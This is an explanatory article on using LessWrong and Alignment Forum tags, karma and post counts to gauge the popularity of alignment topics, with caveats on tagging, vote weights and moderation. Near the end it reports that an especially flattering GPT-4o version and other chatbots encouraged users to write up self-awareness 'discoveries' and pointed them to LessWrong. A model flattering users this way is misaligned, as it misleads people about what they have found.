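# LessWrong and Alignment Forum tag and post statistics as indicators of alignment topic popularity

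## The two forums and the records they keep

LessWrong is a public discussion site on rationality and artificial intelligence. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller, curated site for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. One team runs both sites from one database, and a good deal of alignment research first appears on them as blog posts. Each post has a public date, score and comment thread, and many have topic labels called tags. Analysts count these to track which research topics are gaining or losing attention. No forum directly measures attention, meaning the time and thought people give to a topic, so how useful the counts are depends on how posts get onto the two sites and what the database records about them.

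### From a group blog to two linked sites

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky started in November 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky used many posts from that blog to seed a new community site. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the move to February, while an article on the EA Forum (the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site that runs on the same software) dates it to early March.

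Activity peaked in 2011–13 and was lowest in 2016–17. It seems to have fallen mainly because prominent writers went elsewhere. Scott Alexander, one of the most prolific, set up a separate blog, and others put their time into offline projects in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the EA Forum's history, Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, but according to LessWrong's, a growing base of support left Yudkowsky free to concentrate on AI research. If LessWrong's account is even partly right, one of the site's main authors on AI was posting less while doing more AI research.

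In 2017 a new team under Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched the site on new code. *A brief history of LessWrong* describes this as the first time the site had full-time developers, and dates the recovery in activity to that point. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and still runs the site. The total number of posts was very different in 2012, 2016 and 2019, so ten posts on a topic would be a different share of the total in each of those years.

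Alignment research gained a second public forum on 18 March 2015, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public after several months of private use (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written on LessWrong, according to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015). The forum deliberately covered a narrow range of topics, including corrigibility (how to build a system that does not resist correction) and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out), and excluded general machine learning, existential risk and "non-technical philosophizing".

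Three years later, Raymond Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) gave two reasons for replacing the old forum. The site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join, and its focus, agent foundations, was only one approach to alignment, whose researchers needed to talk to people who favoured others. The EA Forum dates the beta announcement to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018. Habryka's launch post, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), promised to import everything from the old forum, redirect its web addresses and shut it down.

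Because of that import, LessWrong's database now contains posts from 2015 that did not appear on LessWrong that year, including LaVictoire's welcome note. A historical chart that counts decision theory posts for 2015 therefore combines posts from two communities.

The forum's first months also show that post counts can rise for reasons other than growing interest. During the beta, a reader commenting on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* asked why so many posts had appeared in one day. Participants in MIRI's summer fellowship had spent the day writing up their ideas for the new site. The same exercise had produced about two posts the year before. At the official launch, the team began releasing three introductory series at roughly one post a day, including *Embedded Agency* (on agents that are part of the world they reason about) and *Value Learning*. A chart of those topics will therefore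 show a surge in late 2018, much of which comes from the publishing schedule.

### How a post reaches the Alignment Forum

Everything on the Alignment Forum is also on LessWrong. The reverse is not true, and what separates the two sets is a process of selection. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, which dates from 2021, sets out three routes:

1. A member posts directly. There were then about 50 to 100 members, and the software copies whatever they write to LessWrong at once.
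2. Somebody posts on LessWrong, and a member or an administrator promotes the post to the Alignment Forum.
3. A non-member submits a post to the Alignment Forum, a route that opened in August 2021. Reviewers decide within three days and give at least a one-sentence reason if they refuse. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever they decide.

Anyone with an account can comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, and Alignment Forum members can also promote good comments to the Alignment Forum. Membership is hard to get, since working on alignment for a living is not enough, and some users objected to that from the first day of the beta.

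Much of the forum's content comes through promotion. By its third birthday, the forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments from "several hundred researchers". Since the membership was at most a hundred or so and grew slowly, most of those contributors must have come in by the second or third route. Two thousand posts in three years is a little under two a day. According to the forum's launch FAQ of October 2018, the 34 people who answered a survey during the beta had predicted that they would write a combined 0.99 posts a day.

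Adding the Alignment Forum and LessWrong counts together includes every Alignment Forum post twice, because all of them are also on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum count depends on both how much people write and how much members promote, so a fall could come from either. The selection is also strict by design. The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ page describes a site where researchers can rely on finding only material they are interested in seeing, "even at the expense of some false negatives". Some good alignment posts are therefore only on LessWrong, and a count from the Alignment Forum alone omits them.

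### What the database stores and how to get it out

The database stores each post's date, authors, title and full text. It also stores the post's tags, which users attach and vote on, its score and the number of votes behind it, and every comment with its score. A link in the text to another post on the same site is called a pingback, and analysts use pingbacks somewhat like citations.

Outsiders can access nearly all of these records. The simplest way is to read the site's archive pages, which list posts by day, score or tag. For larger requests, a program can get data through the site's programming interface without loading web pages. LessWrong's interface uses a query language called GraphQL. The program lists the fields it wants, such as the date, score, vote count and number of comments, and receives them for each matching post. The *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism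 Forum* gives sample queries and explains that users can filter and sort only in ways the site's programmers have already provided for. For example, a query can't rank posts by points per vote or find the users who have earned the most karma in the past few days.

Analysts can get around this by downloading all the data and computing the statistics themselves. In the comments under *Database dumps of the EA Forum*, one user shared code for fetching the main data on every forum post, along with a topic model (an automatic grouping of posts by their vocabulary) built from the results. Another user who ran the code got an error message. LessWrong's current documentation also describes simpler ways to retrieve posts, comments, tags and users, aimed mostly at AI agents. These return at most 100 items per list, which suits following recent posts better than analysing all seventeen years of them.

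Analysts can also start from somebody else's copy. The dataset *lesswrong 260509*, from May 2026, contains 45,933 posts by 6,581 authors and 906,338 comments. It is convenient, and it shows what to check before trusting any such copy:

- It has no field for tags. Anyone who wants to count by tag has to fetch the tags separately.
- It has room for one author per post, so a paper-length post by five people counts as the work of whoever's account published it. Another 1,510 posts, some of them old imports, have no author at all.
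- It leaves out drafts, unlisted posts, posts that moderators have not approved, and "shortform", the brief notes that users post without making a full post of them.
- The scores are those of 6–9 May 2026. A post from 2012 carries every vote it has received since, so its score cannot show when readers approved of it.

The earliest post in the dataset is dated 1 January 2005, four years before LessWrong existed. Imported posts can evidently keep older dates, so a chart that starts in 2005 includes posts from other sites.

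### What a vote is worth

A post's karma is the sum of the votes on it, but the votes are not equal. Each user also has a karma total, earned from votes on everything that user has written, and a higher total makes the user's own votes count for more. A single click casts an ordinary vote. Holding the button down casts a strong one. jimrandomh and other contributors keep the scale on a page of the site:

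| Voter's karma (at least) | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma adds 10 points to a post, as much as ten ordinary upvotes from new users or five from users with more than 1,000 karma. Downvotes subtract points on the same scale. Vote strength grows much more slowly than karma, since a 10-point strong vote takes fifty times as much karma as a 5-point one.

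A post can reach 30 points with three strong upvotes from users at the 25,000 level or with one ordinary upvote from each of thirty newcomers. The database publishes the number of votes as well as the score, so an analyst can tell these two cases apart. But twenty ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each and ten ordinary downvotes worth 1 point each also produce 30 points from thirty votes. An analyst can't tell from these two numbers whether a post divided its readers in this way or received thirty upvotes from newcomers.

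The Alignment Forum keeps a second karma score, which appears beside the ordinary one on LessWrong and alone on the Alignment Forum. It counts members' votes and, as Habryka's team clarified in the comments under the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, the votes of non-members who have ever had a post or comment promoted. It reflects specialists' opinions more closely than ordinary karma does.

### Four meanings of "popularity"

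A "popular" alignment topic may be one that people write about a lot, that they read about a lot, that has posts readers approve of, or that many people work on. A topic can be popular in one of these senses but not in another, and the public records cover some of them much better than others.

The forums' records are best for measuring writing. Anyone can count the posts or words on a topic, though it can be hard to decide which posts qualify. These counts include only posts that moderators let through. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in its December 2025 fundraising post that the amount of new content submitted to LessWrong had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-written text.

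Almost no data on readership is public. Page views are recorded in the team's own Google Analytics account, and outsiders see figures only when the team chooses to share them. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in the same post that almost twice as many users visited in 2025 as in previous years, and that sessions and views rose by around 65%. These totals cover the whole site, so they can't be used to determine whether interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) gained or lost readers relative to decision theory. Votes and comments come from readers, but a person who reads a post closely without voting or commenting leaves no public trace.

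Karma measures approval, but only from account holders who chose to vote, some with ten times the weight of others. Direct surveys are rarer. In the beta survey included in the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, 34 respondents rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything). New theoretical work averaged 4.4 and new machine learning work 4.2, while typical forecasting of advanced AI averaged 2.2, or about one post every three or four months. These ratings show what respondents wanted to read, which post counts can't show, but they come from a small group of invited researchers in 2018.

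Post counts mislead most easily when used to estimate how many people work on a topic. In 2025 the team behind LessWrong ran Inkhaven, a residency whose writers posted more or less daily. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* found that monthly posts on the site rose 57%, from 477 to 749, and traced the increase to 21 people in the programme and three imitators. Someone who saw only the monthly totals could conclude that the community had grown by about half.

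Counting distinct authors instead of posts removes most of that distortion, and the public data make this possible. In *lesswrong 260509*, the five most prolific of the 6,581 authors wrote nearly a tenth of all the posts. But an author count still covers only accounts that post, so it misses researchers who publish only at conferences or whose employers keep their work internal.

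## How a post comes to carry a tag

Counting posts or authors by topic requires a rule for deciding which posts are on the topic. Tags are the obvious choice on LessWrong, but the site created them to help readers find old posts worth reading. A tag page is therefore closer to a reading list than to a complete record of posts on the topic, and anyone who counts the posts on it needs to know how they got there.

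### Votes on relevance

Any user can put any tag on any post, including other people's. Adding a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant, and other users can vote for or against it. The sum of these votes is the tag relevance score. The post carries the tag while this score is positive, so users remove a tag by voting it down.

Relevance votes have the same weights as votes on posts. Suppose a newcomer tags a post "Corrigibility" with an ordinary vote worth 1 point. If a user with 1,000 karma disagrees and casts an ordinary downvote worth 2 points, the score drops to −1, and the post disappears from the Corrigibility count until somebody adds at least 2 points. In borderline cases, then, long-standing users largely decide which posts a topic includes.

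According to *Quick Guide to Tagging* (2020), the score reflects both how well the tag fits the post and how good an example of the topic the post is. A post entirely about corrigibility could therefore lose the tag because readers think it is bad.

Few users seem to have cast relevance votes, at least at first. In a comment on *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020), by Ruby of the LessWrong team, one user called relevance voting important but "underserved". When only one person votes on a tag's relevance to a post, that person decides whether the post is counted under the tag.

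The team can overrule any user's tagging decisions. It reviews new tags, changes or deletes poor ones, and occasionally disregards users' votes, for example when it splits a tag in two. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* (2020), the team described itself as the "final arbiters" of tags and their descriptions, though it invited users to argue. Until July 2020, only administrators could create tags. Now anyone can, which is probably one reason so many tags overlap.

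### What taggers leave out

Under LessWrong's *New Tag Guidelines*, a topic should have about three high-quality posts, preferably by at least two authors, before it gets a tag, and no tag should fit hundreds of posts. Some tags far exceed the upper limit. On 22 August 2026, GreaterWrong, an independently run alternative interface to LessWrong, listed 1,493 posts under Interpretability, 1,132 under AI Governance and 771 under AI Control. The lower limit matters more to someone watching for new research topics. If users follow it, the first posts on a topic appear before its tag exists and are counted only if somebody tags them later, and a topic with only one author may never get a tag.

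Taggers also don't aim for completeness once a tag exists. According to the site's advice, not every post needs tags. Taggers can skip a topic that a post barely touches, they can leave out low-quality posts, and they should almost never tag event announcements. This makes sense for a reading list, but if a topic attracts a surge of weak posts, taggers may skip many of them, and the tag count will understate the growth in writing. Some analysts might prefer a count limited to posts that somebody thought worth finding.

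Authors have a reason to tag more generously, because tags bring their posts readers long after publication. Many people also apply a tag based on its name without reading the description, so a tag can "drift" from its intended use, as LessWrong's guidelines warn. By the time of *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, one member of the team had seen this happen with the Biology tag, which users were putting on anything that involved a biological system, even if no biologist would care to read it.

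Drift is hard to reverse. In the same thread, a user pointed out that several posts tagged Logical Induction (a particular method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) were about the wider problem of logical uncertainty. The user created a Logical Uncertainty tag and added all the Logical Induction posts to it, but could not remove the narrower tag from the posts where it didn't belong. The user could only vote against it and hope others did the same. A team member offered to add votes, but most misapplied tags presumably have no one trying to remove them.

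### Tagging the archive in 2020

On 28 July 2020, when LessWrong was eleven years old, Ruby's *Tagging Open Call* asked volunteers to help tag the whole archive. A progress bar on the front page showed how many of the 4,735 posts with at least 25 karma had a tag. All of them had one by 22 August, going by the dates of the announcements on LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page.

Most tags on posts from the site's first decade were added in 2020 or later. This helps with historical charts because the same vocabulary covers every year. For example, a tagger in 2020 could put "Corrigibility" on a post from 2010 whose author had never heard the word. But the vocabulary reflects the topics people still recognised in 2020. A line of research that was popular in 2011 but was forgotten before it got a common name may have no tag, in which case a chart based on tags can't show its decline.

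The threshold of 25 karma was harder for older posts to reach. A comment in the thread explained that an upvote on the old site was worth only 1 point, whereas by 2020 an ordinary upvote from most long-time users was worth 2, and strong votes brought the average to 3 or 4. The team had not yet recalculated the old votes. The commenter thought that 25 points in the early days were roughly equivalent to 50 in 2020. The drive therefore left out decent early posts with 15 or 20 points.

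A post needed only one tag to count towards the bar, so a full bar also did not mean that posts had all the tags that fitted them. The organisers noticed that they could fill the bar fairly easily by giving every remaining post a core tag, one of the few broad tags such as AI or Rationality. One volunteer worried that a post with a single tag would look finished and nobody would return to add the others. The organisers supplied a spreadsheet of heavily viewed posts that still lacked a narrower tag, which probably helped, but mainly for those posts. I expect the early record for the narrower alignment tags to be most complete for well-known posts and patchy for less known ones.

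Later totals don't separate new writing from late tagging either. Ruby's call for volunteers gave 81 as the number of LessWrong posts on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. GreaterWrong's list of August 2026 had 309. Some of the extra 228 are new posts and some may be old posts that taggers found later. An analyst can tell them apart because each tag has a public log of who applied it to which post and when. If most of the tags on posts from 2012 date from August 2020, the chart for 2012 reflects the work of that month's volunteers.

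### TagWrong and the limits of automatic tagging

LessWrong readers can hide or promote posts on their front page by tag. This used to work badly for new posts, which could go many hours without tags. A reader who had hidden AI would still see AI posts that had not yet been tagged. On 28 January 2023, *LW Filter Tags* announced that a language model set up by jimrandomh was now tagging new posts under the account name TagWrong. The model applied only the core tags, which were then Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community.

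TagWrong probably sped up AI tagging more than it increased the share of AI posts that got the tag, since moderators already made sure that almost every post had at least one core tag. It also came too late to explain much of the rise in AI-tagged posts during 2022. AI posts can still lack the AI tag, because the moderators' standard requires only one core tag. A post on AI regulation tagged only World Optimization meets that standard but is missing from the AI count.

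Some posts very likely have no core tag. In August 2026 the core tags, which numbered seven after Site Meta was added, had 46,716 uses in total. The public dataset from May of that year already contained 45,933 posts. If more than about 800 posts carry two core tags, which seems very likely, then others must carry none.

According to the same announcement, the team hoped to extend TagWrong to more tags but lacked training data. Users had not reliably applied most tags to the older posts that fit them, and the team had no good way to tell posts where someone had considered a tag and rejected it from posts nobody had checked. A classifier needs examples of posts that a tag doesn't fit, and the database doesn't identify them. Analysts who count tags have the same problem, because a missing tag is only weak evidence that a post is off the topic.

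Judging by the logs, automatic tagging does not seem to have reached the narrower alignment tags by the spring of 2025. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Control* page lists 19 posts that received that tag in February and March 2025, all tagged by people. LessWrong's *AI Control* page lists another 17 from April, also all tagged by people, mostly the posts' own authors and sometimes moderators. Entries from 2024 on LessWrong's *Aligned AI Proposals* page look the same. The AI Alignment Forum has another bot, Review Bot, but it applies an administrative tag to posts on many subjects.

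The tag list of August 2026 makes it doubtful that the team later extended TagWrong. It shows only 14 posts under Emergent Misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and 8 under AI Alignment. A classifier that checked every new post against those tags would surely have found more.

### Coverage and precision

Tags can go wrong by missing posts or by including posts that don't belong. Tag coverage is the share of posts truly about a topic that carry its tag. Tag precision is the share of posts carrying a tag that are truly about its topic. (Coverage goes by the name "recall" in research on search engines.)

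Together they determine how the tagged count relates to the number an analyst wants. Multiplying the true posts by the coverage gives the number of correctly tagged posts. Multiplying all the tagged posts by the precision gives the same number. Setting the two equal and dividing by precision:

**tagged posts = true posts × coverage ÷ precision**

Suppose that a topic has 100 true posts in one year and 80 in the next, and that precision is perfect in both. In the first year only half of the true posts get the tag, so the tagged count is 50. By the second year authors know about the tag and coverage is 75%, so the tagged count is 60. The topic has shrunk by a fifth and the chart shows it growing by a fifth. The table adds two variations on the second year:

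| Case | True posts | Coverage | Precision | Tagged posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 100 | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Second year, coverage unchanged | 80 | 50% | 100% | 40 |
| Second year, coverage higher | 80 | 75% | 100% | 60 |
| Second year, coverage higher and tag applied loosely | 80 | 75% | 60% | 100 |

With loose tagging, the tagged count doubles while the topic shrinks. In the row with unchanged coverage, the tagged count falls by one fifth, from 50 to 40, as does the true count. Even a tag that misses half of the posts on its topic gives the right trend if it misses half every year. But even a small change in the ratio of coverage to precision can distort the trend. A 10% drop in tagged posts could come from coverage slipping from 70% to 63%, with no change in the topic.

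Comparisons between topics are less reliable, because tagging errors may differ between topics. If Interpretability has twice as many tagged posts as AI Control, the difference could partly reflect how diligently authors in each area tag their posts.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the tagged posts and counting how many are on topic. This is worth doing because many tagged posts may be off topic, as the logs for the AI Control tag illustrate. AI control is research on preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Of the 19 posts in the AI Alignment Forum's log for February and March 2025, only one has a title clearly about this research, Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. One account contributed 8 of the 19, with titles such as *Places of Loving Grace* and *Rational Utopia & Narrow Way There*. In LessWrong's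 log for April, about 6 of the 17 titles clearly fit, including a literature review and a paper on controlling AI agents by resampling their actions.

Titles are a crude way to judge posts, and a few of the others might turn out to be about control research on a full reading. Voters may also have removed some of these tags later, so the logs probably make the tag look less accurate than it is. Still, the batch of 19 posts seems to have included one on control research and the batch of 17 six, a change that an analyst who saw only the totals would have missed.

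Coverage is harder to measure because the missing posts aren't on the tag page. The analyst has to read a random sample of posts from the whole site, pick out those on the topic, and count how many have the tag. Even a large topic makes up little of such a sample. Interpretability's 1,493 tagged posts are about 3% of the site, so a sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about 30. Sampling from the 20,017 posts with the AI tag would raise that to about 75, provided that nearly all interpretability posts also have the AI tag. For a tag with 50 posts, it would be better to search the text of posts for likely phrases and check the results by hand.

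### Renamed, merged and late tags

All of this assumes that a tag keeps the same meaning from year to year. When the team renames a tag, its posts stay attached and its old web address leads to the new one, so the count continues, but people may start using the tag for something else. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, for example, a user suggested turning a tag for DeepMind's "Alpha" family of algorithms into a tag for DeepMind as a whole. The August 2026 list has a DeepMind tag with 92 posts and no tag for the Alpha family, so the team seems to have taken the suggestion. A rise in that tag's count after the change would be weak evidence of growing interest in the algorithms.

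The AI tag has a similar history. Early pages such as LessWrong's *Tag Index* and *Core Tag Examples* list it as "AI Alignment". In January 2022 a user asked, in *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?*, where the alignment posts were. One reply was that the AI tag was the alignment tag, and that the shorter name fitted better on the page. Another was that no tag covered all of alignment and nothing else, although about 12 of the 15 posts with the highest relevance scores under AI were about alignment. That would give the AI tag a precision of 80% as an alignment tag, but the highest-scoring posts are not a random sample. A year later *LW Filter Tags* defined the tag as covering anything related to AI and machine learning. The tag's precision as a measure of alignment research depends on which definition taggers had in mind.

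In August 2026, the "AI Alignment" tag had 8 posts and the "AI Safety" tag had 99. Neither number is a good indicator of how often people on LessWrong discuss the subject.

Merging tags can suddenly increase a tag's post count. One user created a tag called "Debate (AI safety technique)" before discovering that "AI safety via debate" already existed. In the comments under LessWrong's guidelines, a commenter suggested first deciding whether the two tags cover the same concept. If they do, the commenter proposed that users agree on a name and merge them. If not, users would write descriptions that distinguish the tags and check which posts belong under each. Only "Debate (AI safety technique)" remained in August 2026, with 150 posts. Comparing snapshots of a tag from before and after a merger would show growth that came from combining the tags.

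Unmerged duplicate tags cause the opposite error. The August 2026 list has both "Information theory", with 91 posts, and "Information Theory", with 159. Together they cover between 159 posts, if every post under the smaller tag also carries the larger one, and 250, if none does. To find the exact number, an analyst has to download both lists and count each post once. The number of tags also grew suddenly in November 2020, when the team finished moving over five hundred pages from the site's old wiki, according to *Latest & Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates*. Some pages became new tags, and the team merged others into existing tags on the same concept, as LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* explains.

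If a topic is older than its tag, the tag's post counts can show a false rise. Suppose people write 40 posts a year on a topic, and somebody creates a tag for it in the fifth year. Authors then tag 75% of new posts, but only a quarter of the old ones ever get the tag. The chart rises from 10 posts a year to 30 in the year the tag appears, although the topic hasn't grown. Tagging can also produce a false decline. Someone may create a tag, add it to every old post that fits, and then stop tagging, so the topic seems to fade from then on. The 2020 drive could have had this effect on a larger scale, because there was an organised search for missing tags on posts from before August 2020, while posts from the following years relied on readers who happened to notice that a tag was missing.

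Posts on two topics are hard to count even when everybody tags carefully. A post that uses interpretability to look for deception in a model can carry both the Interpretability and Deceptive Alignment tags, so adding up the tag counts includes it twice. The analyst can accept the double counting, count the post as half under each tag, or assign it to its main topic, and should say which. The choice also changes what counts as an error. If "about deceptive alignment" means that deception is the main subject, the Deceptive Alignment tag on this post lowers precision, but if a substantial discussion is enough, leaving the tag off would lower coverage. Two people auditing the same tag could therefore agree on what every post contains and still report different precision and coverage.

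## Counting posts and calculating shares

Once an analyst has settled which posts belong to a topic, the simplest figure to report is the post count, the number of posts in a period. Dividing that by all the posts in some comparison group gives the post share. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a topic accounts for 40 of the 400 alignment posts in one year and 80 of the 1,600 a few years later. Its count has doubled, but its share has halved, from 10% to 5%, because the total quadrupled in the meantime:

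**growth in share = growth in the topic's posts ÷ growth in all posts = 2 ÷ 4 = ½**

The count shows how much new work there is to read, while the share shows whether writers increasingly prefer the topic to its rivals. Neither figure shows whether anyone abandoned the topic. The people who wrote the first 40 posts may all still be writing about it, while most newcomers chose something else. An analyst has to compare the authors' names to find out.

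The share also depends on the comparison group. Posts tagged Interpretability are about 3% of LessWrong's total but 7% of its AI posts. The two shares can even trend in different directions, as in this invented example:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts on the topic | 30 | 60 |
| AI posts | 250 | 750 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of AI posts | 12% | 8% |
| Share of all posts | 3% | 4% |

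The topic's share of all posts rose only because AI's share did, while its share of AI posts fell. For questions about alignment research, AI posts are usually the better comparison group, since a topic's share of all posts also depends on how much people write about unrelated subjects such as cooking and dating.

The AI Alignment Forum is a third, much smaller comparison group. In September 2025 it listed 3,197 posts with the AI tag, roughly a sixth of LessWrong's total a year later. A topic can have a larger share there simply because members like to promote posts about it.

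### The jump in AI posts in 2022

In 2022 the LessWrong team charted the monthly number of posts under each core tag over about two years. According to LessWrong's *The Core Tags*, the team designed the then six core tags to cover everything on the site with little overlap, so their shares should add up to only a little over 100%. This makes them better suited to a chart of shares than the narrower tags, which overlap heavily.

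During 2021 no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply, while the numbers for most other tags stayed about the same. The chart included every post with a karma of zero or more. AI's share was even larger with a higher cut-off, so low-karma posts can't have been the main source of the rise.

Because the other tags held steady, their shares had to fall. Suppose a month has 300 posts, of which 75 are about AI and 45 are Practical. If AI triples to 225 posts and nothing else changes, the total rises to 450. AI's share goes from 25% to 50%, and Practical's drops from 15% to 10% even though it still has 45 posts. A topic that already dominates a site can also keep growing fast without gaining much share. If AI then doubles to 450 posts, its share rises only to 67%.

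The team may have helped keep the line for Rationality steady. It was worried about the site's direction, so it had commissioned a polished version of the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and had it posted in instalments over a month as an "emergency injection of rationality". The chart would count those instalments as ordinary posts.

The team member who wrote up the chart proposed several causes, as impressions rather than findings:

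- In April Eliezer Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which was very pessimistic about the chances of solving alignment, and a little later *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons for the pessimism.
- Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time as the first essay.
- Programmes that recruit people into alignment research, such as SERI MATS (now MATS) and Refine, were starting to produce a new wave of full-time researchers.

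Monthly totals can't separate causes that coincide like this, but they do rule out ChatGPT as the trigger, since it came out in November of that year. There is some testimony for the first cause. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, quoted in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the "Death With Dignity" post. But Wentworth based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, and people who start posting on LessWrong are more likely than others to have been influenced by a LessWrong post.

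The recruitment programmes seem to explain less, at least directly. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's tag list, the MATS Program tag had 372 posts and the Refine tag had 34 by August 2026. Together they account for about 2% of all AI posts. The programmes' true contribution is surely larger, because nobody adds the MATS tag to posts that former participants write two years later. An analyst could estimate it better by matching lists of past participants to account names.

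The rise in AI posts may also have discouraged posts on other subjects. In the discussion of the chart, one reader reported skipping almost all the AI posts because there were too many, and visiting the site less as a result. Another, who found the subject distressing, had hidden the AI tag and was close to blocking the whole site. If readers like these had been writing about other subjects and stopped, AI's share would have risen further even with no more AI posts. The team evidently took this risk seriously, because within months it gave Rationality and World Modeling posts a small boost on the front page, according to *LW Filter Tags*.

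### AI's share in 2025 and 2026

The team doesn't seem to have published an updated version of the chart, so recent estimates of AI's share have to come from cumulative totals. Dividing the AI tag's 20,017 posts by the 45,933 in the *lesswrong 260509* dataset gives 44%. This slightly overstates AI's share of all posts ever published because the tag count is three months newer than the dataset.

That figure averages over the site's whole history, including years when AI was a minority interest, so the share in recent years must be well above it. If AI made up at most 30% of posts up to the end of 2021, and about half of the site's posts date from after that, at least 57% of the later posts would have to be about AI for the average to reach 44%. Both assumptions are rough, since AI's share could have been higher in some years before 2021 and the split between early and late posts is a guess.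 But they would have to be quite far off for the recent share to be as low as 44%.

Reading titles by hand is a poor substitute unless the sample is large. Of seven posts that LessWrong (2025) lists for 2 December 2025, three are about AI: one on how a Claude model describes its experiences, one on arguing that an AI system is safe, and MIRI's fundraiser. Of seven high-scoring posts that LessWrong (2026) lists from the first months of 2026, three have titles that are clearly about AI, while others concern caffeine and the claim that somebody had uploaded a fly's brain. Together, six of the fourteen posts, or 43%, are about AI. The fourteen aren't a random sample, but even if they were, the true share could be anything from about 18% to 71%. A random sample of around 400 posts would narrow that range to about five percentage points either way.

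A better method is to download each month's posts with their tags and redo the 2022 chart with the same zero-karma cut-off. The result would be comparable with the 30% ceiling of 2021, unlike a figure based on titles or a different cut-off.

### Why the total changes

A change in the total number of posts alters every topic's share, and the largest change has come from LessWrong's growth. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, almost all measures of activity at the end of 2024 were four to five times their 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. If posts grew at that rate, a topic with 20 posts in 2017 would have needed 80 to 100 in 2024 to keep its share. A topic that stayed at 20 would seem much less popular, even if the same people were still writing about it at the same pace.

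The growth wasn't steady either. Many of the measures peaked in 2023, after a spike that Lightcone attributes to ChatGPT, *AGI Ruin* and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. Lightcone also suspected that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major funder of effective altruism, had reduced activity. When the total number of posts falls, counts understate a topic's popularity. If the total falls by 20% and posts on a topic fall by 10%, the topic's share rises by an eighth.

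Training programmes add posts in a more targeted way. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, an organiser of the Dovetail fellowship, which trains people in agent foundations, says the programme likes its fellows to write LessWrong posts about their work. It set up a place for them to introduce themselves and collect the karma they need to get started. A few extra posts would barely change the count for a large topic, but Agent Foundations had only 345 tagged posts in August 2026, or about 30 a year if most of them date from after 2015. Ten fellows writing one post each would add about a third to an average year's count.

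Such posts reflect real work, since the fellows spend months on the topic. But the programme also makes their work more visible than that of researchers whom nobody asks to post. If Dovetail stopped encouraging posts, the count would drop while the number of people doing agent foundations stayed the same. Posts on a small topic are therefore worth counting both with and without those by programme participants.

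### Submissions that readers never see

The published total also depends on what moderators reject. LessWrong's team reviews each new user's first post or comment before it appears. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, moderators used to have to either publish weak submissions and let readers vote them down, or block them without anyone knowing. In 2023 they began rejecting more of these submissions and listing the rejected ones on a public page, usually with a reason.

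Moderators don't hold every subject to the same standard. One moderator preferred newcomers to post something easier to judge before they posted fiction. The team set a fairly high bar for newcomers writing about AI because so many were arriving, and one of the stock reasons for rejection is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content". The AI count from 2023 onwards is therefore lower than it would have been under the old practice. The effect is smaller in a chart with a zero-karma cut-off, like the one from 2022, because readers would have voted many of the rejected posts below zero anyway.

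Language models then made the review far more important. In mid-2025 Raemon, a member of the site's team, estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were writing up a chat with a language model as the discovery of an emergent, self-aware process. Raemon then posted a colleague's table showing an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1. That is about 240 submissions a month, or about half the 477 posts the site published in October 2025. If moderators had let them all through, every other topic's share would have dropped by about a third.

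This surge is weak evidence of interest in alignment, because chatbots were both encouraging people to write these posts and directing them to LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure's chart of rejected posts shows a jump in March 2025, which the organisation attributes to the release of an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A reader who spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery found that every one suggested LessWrong.

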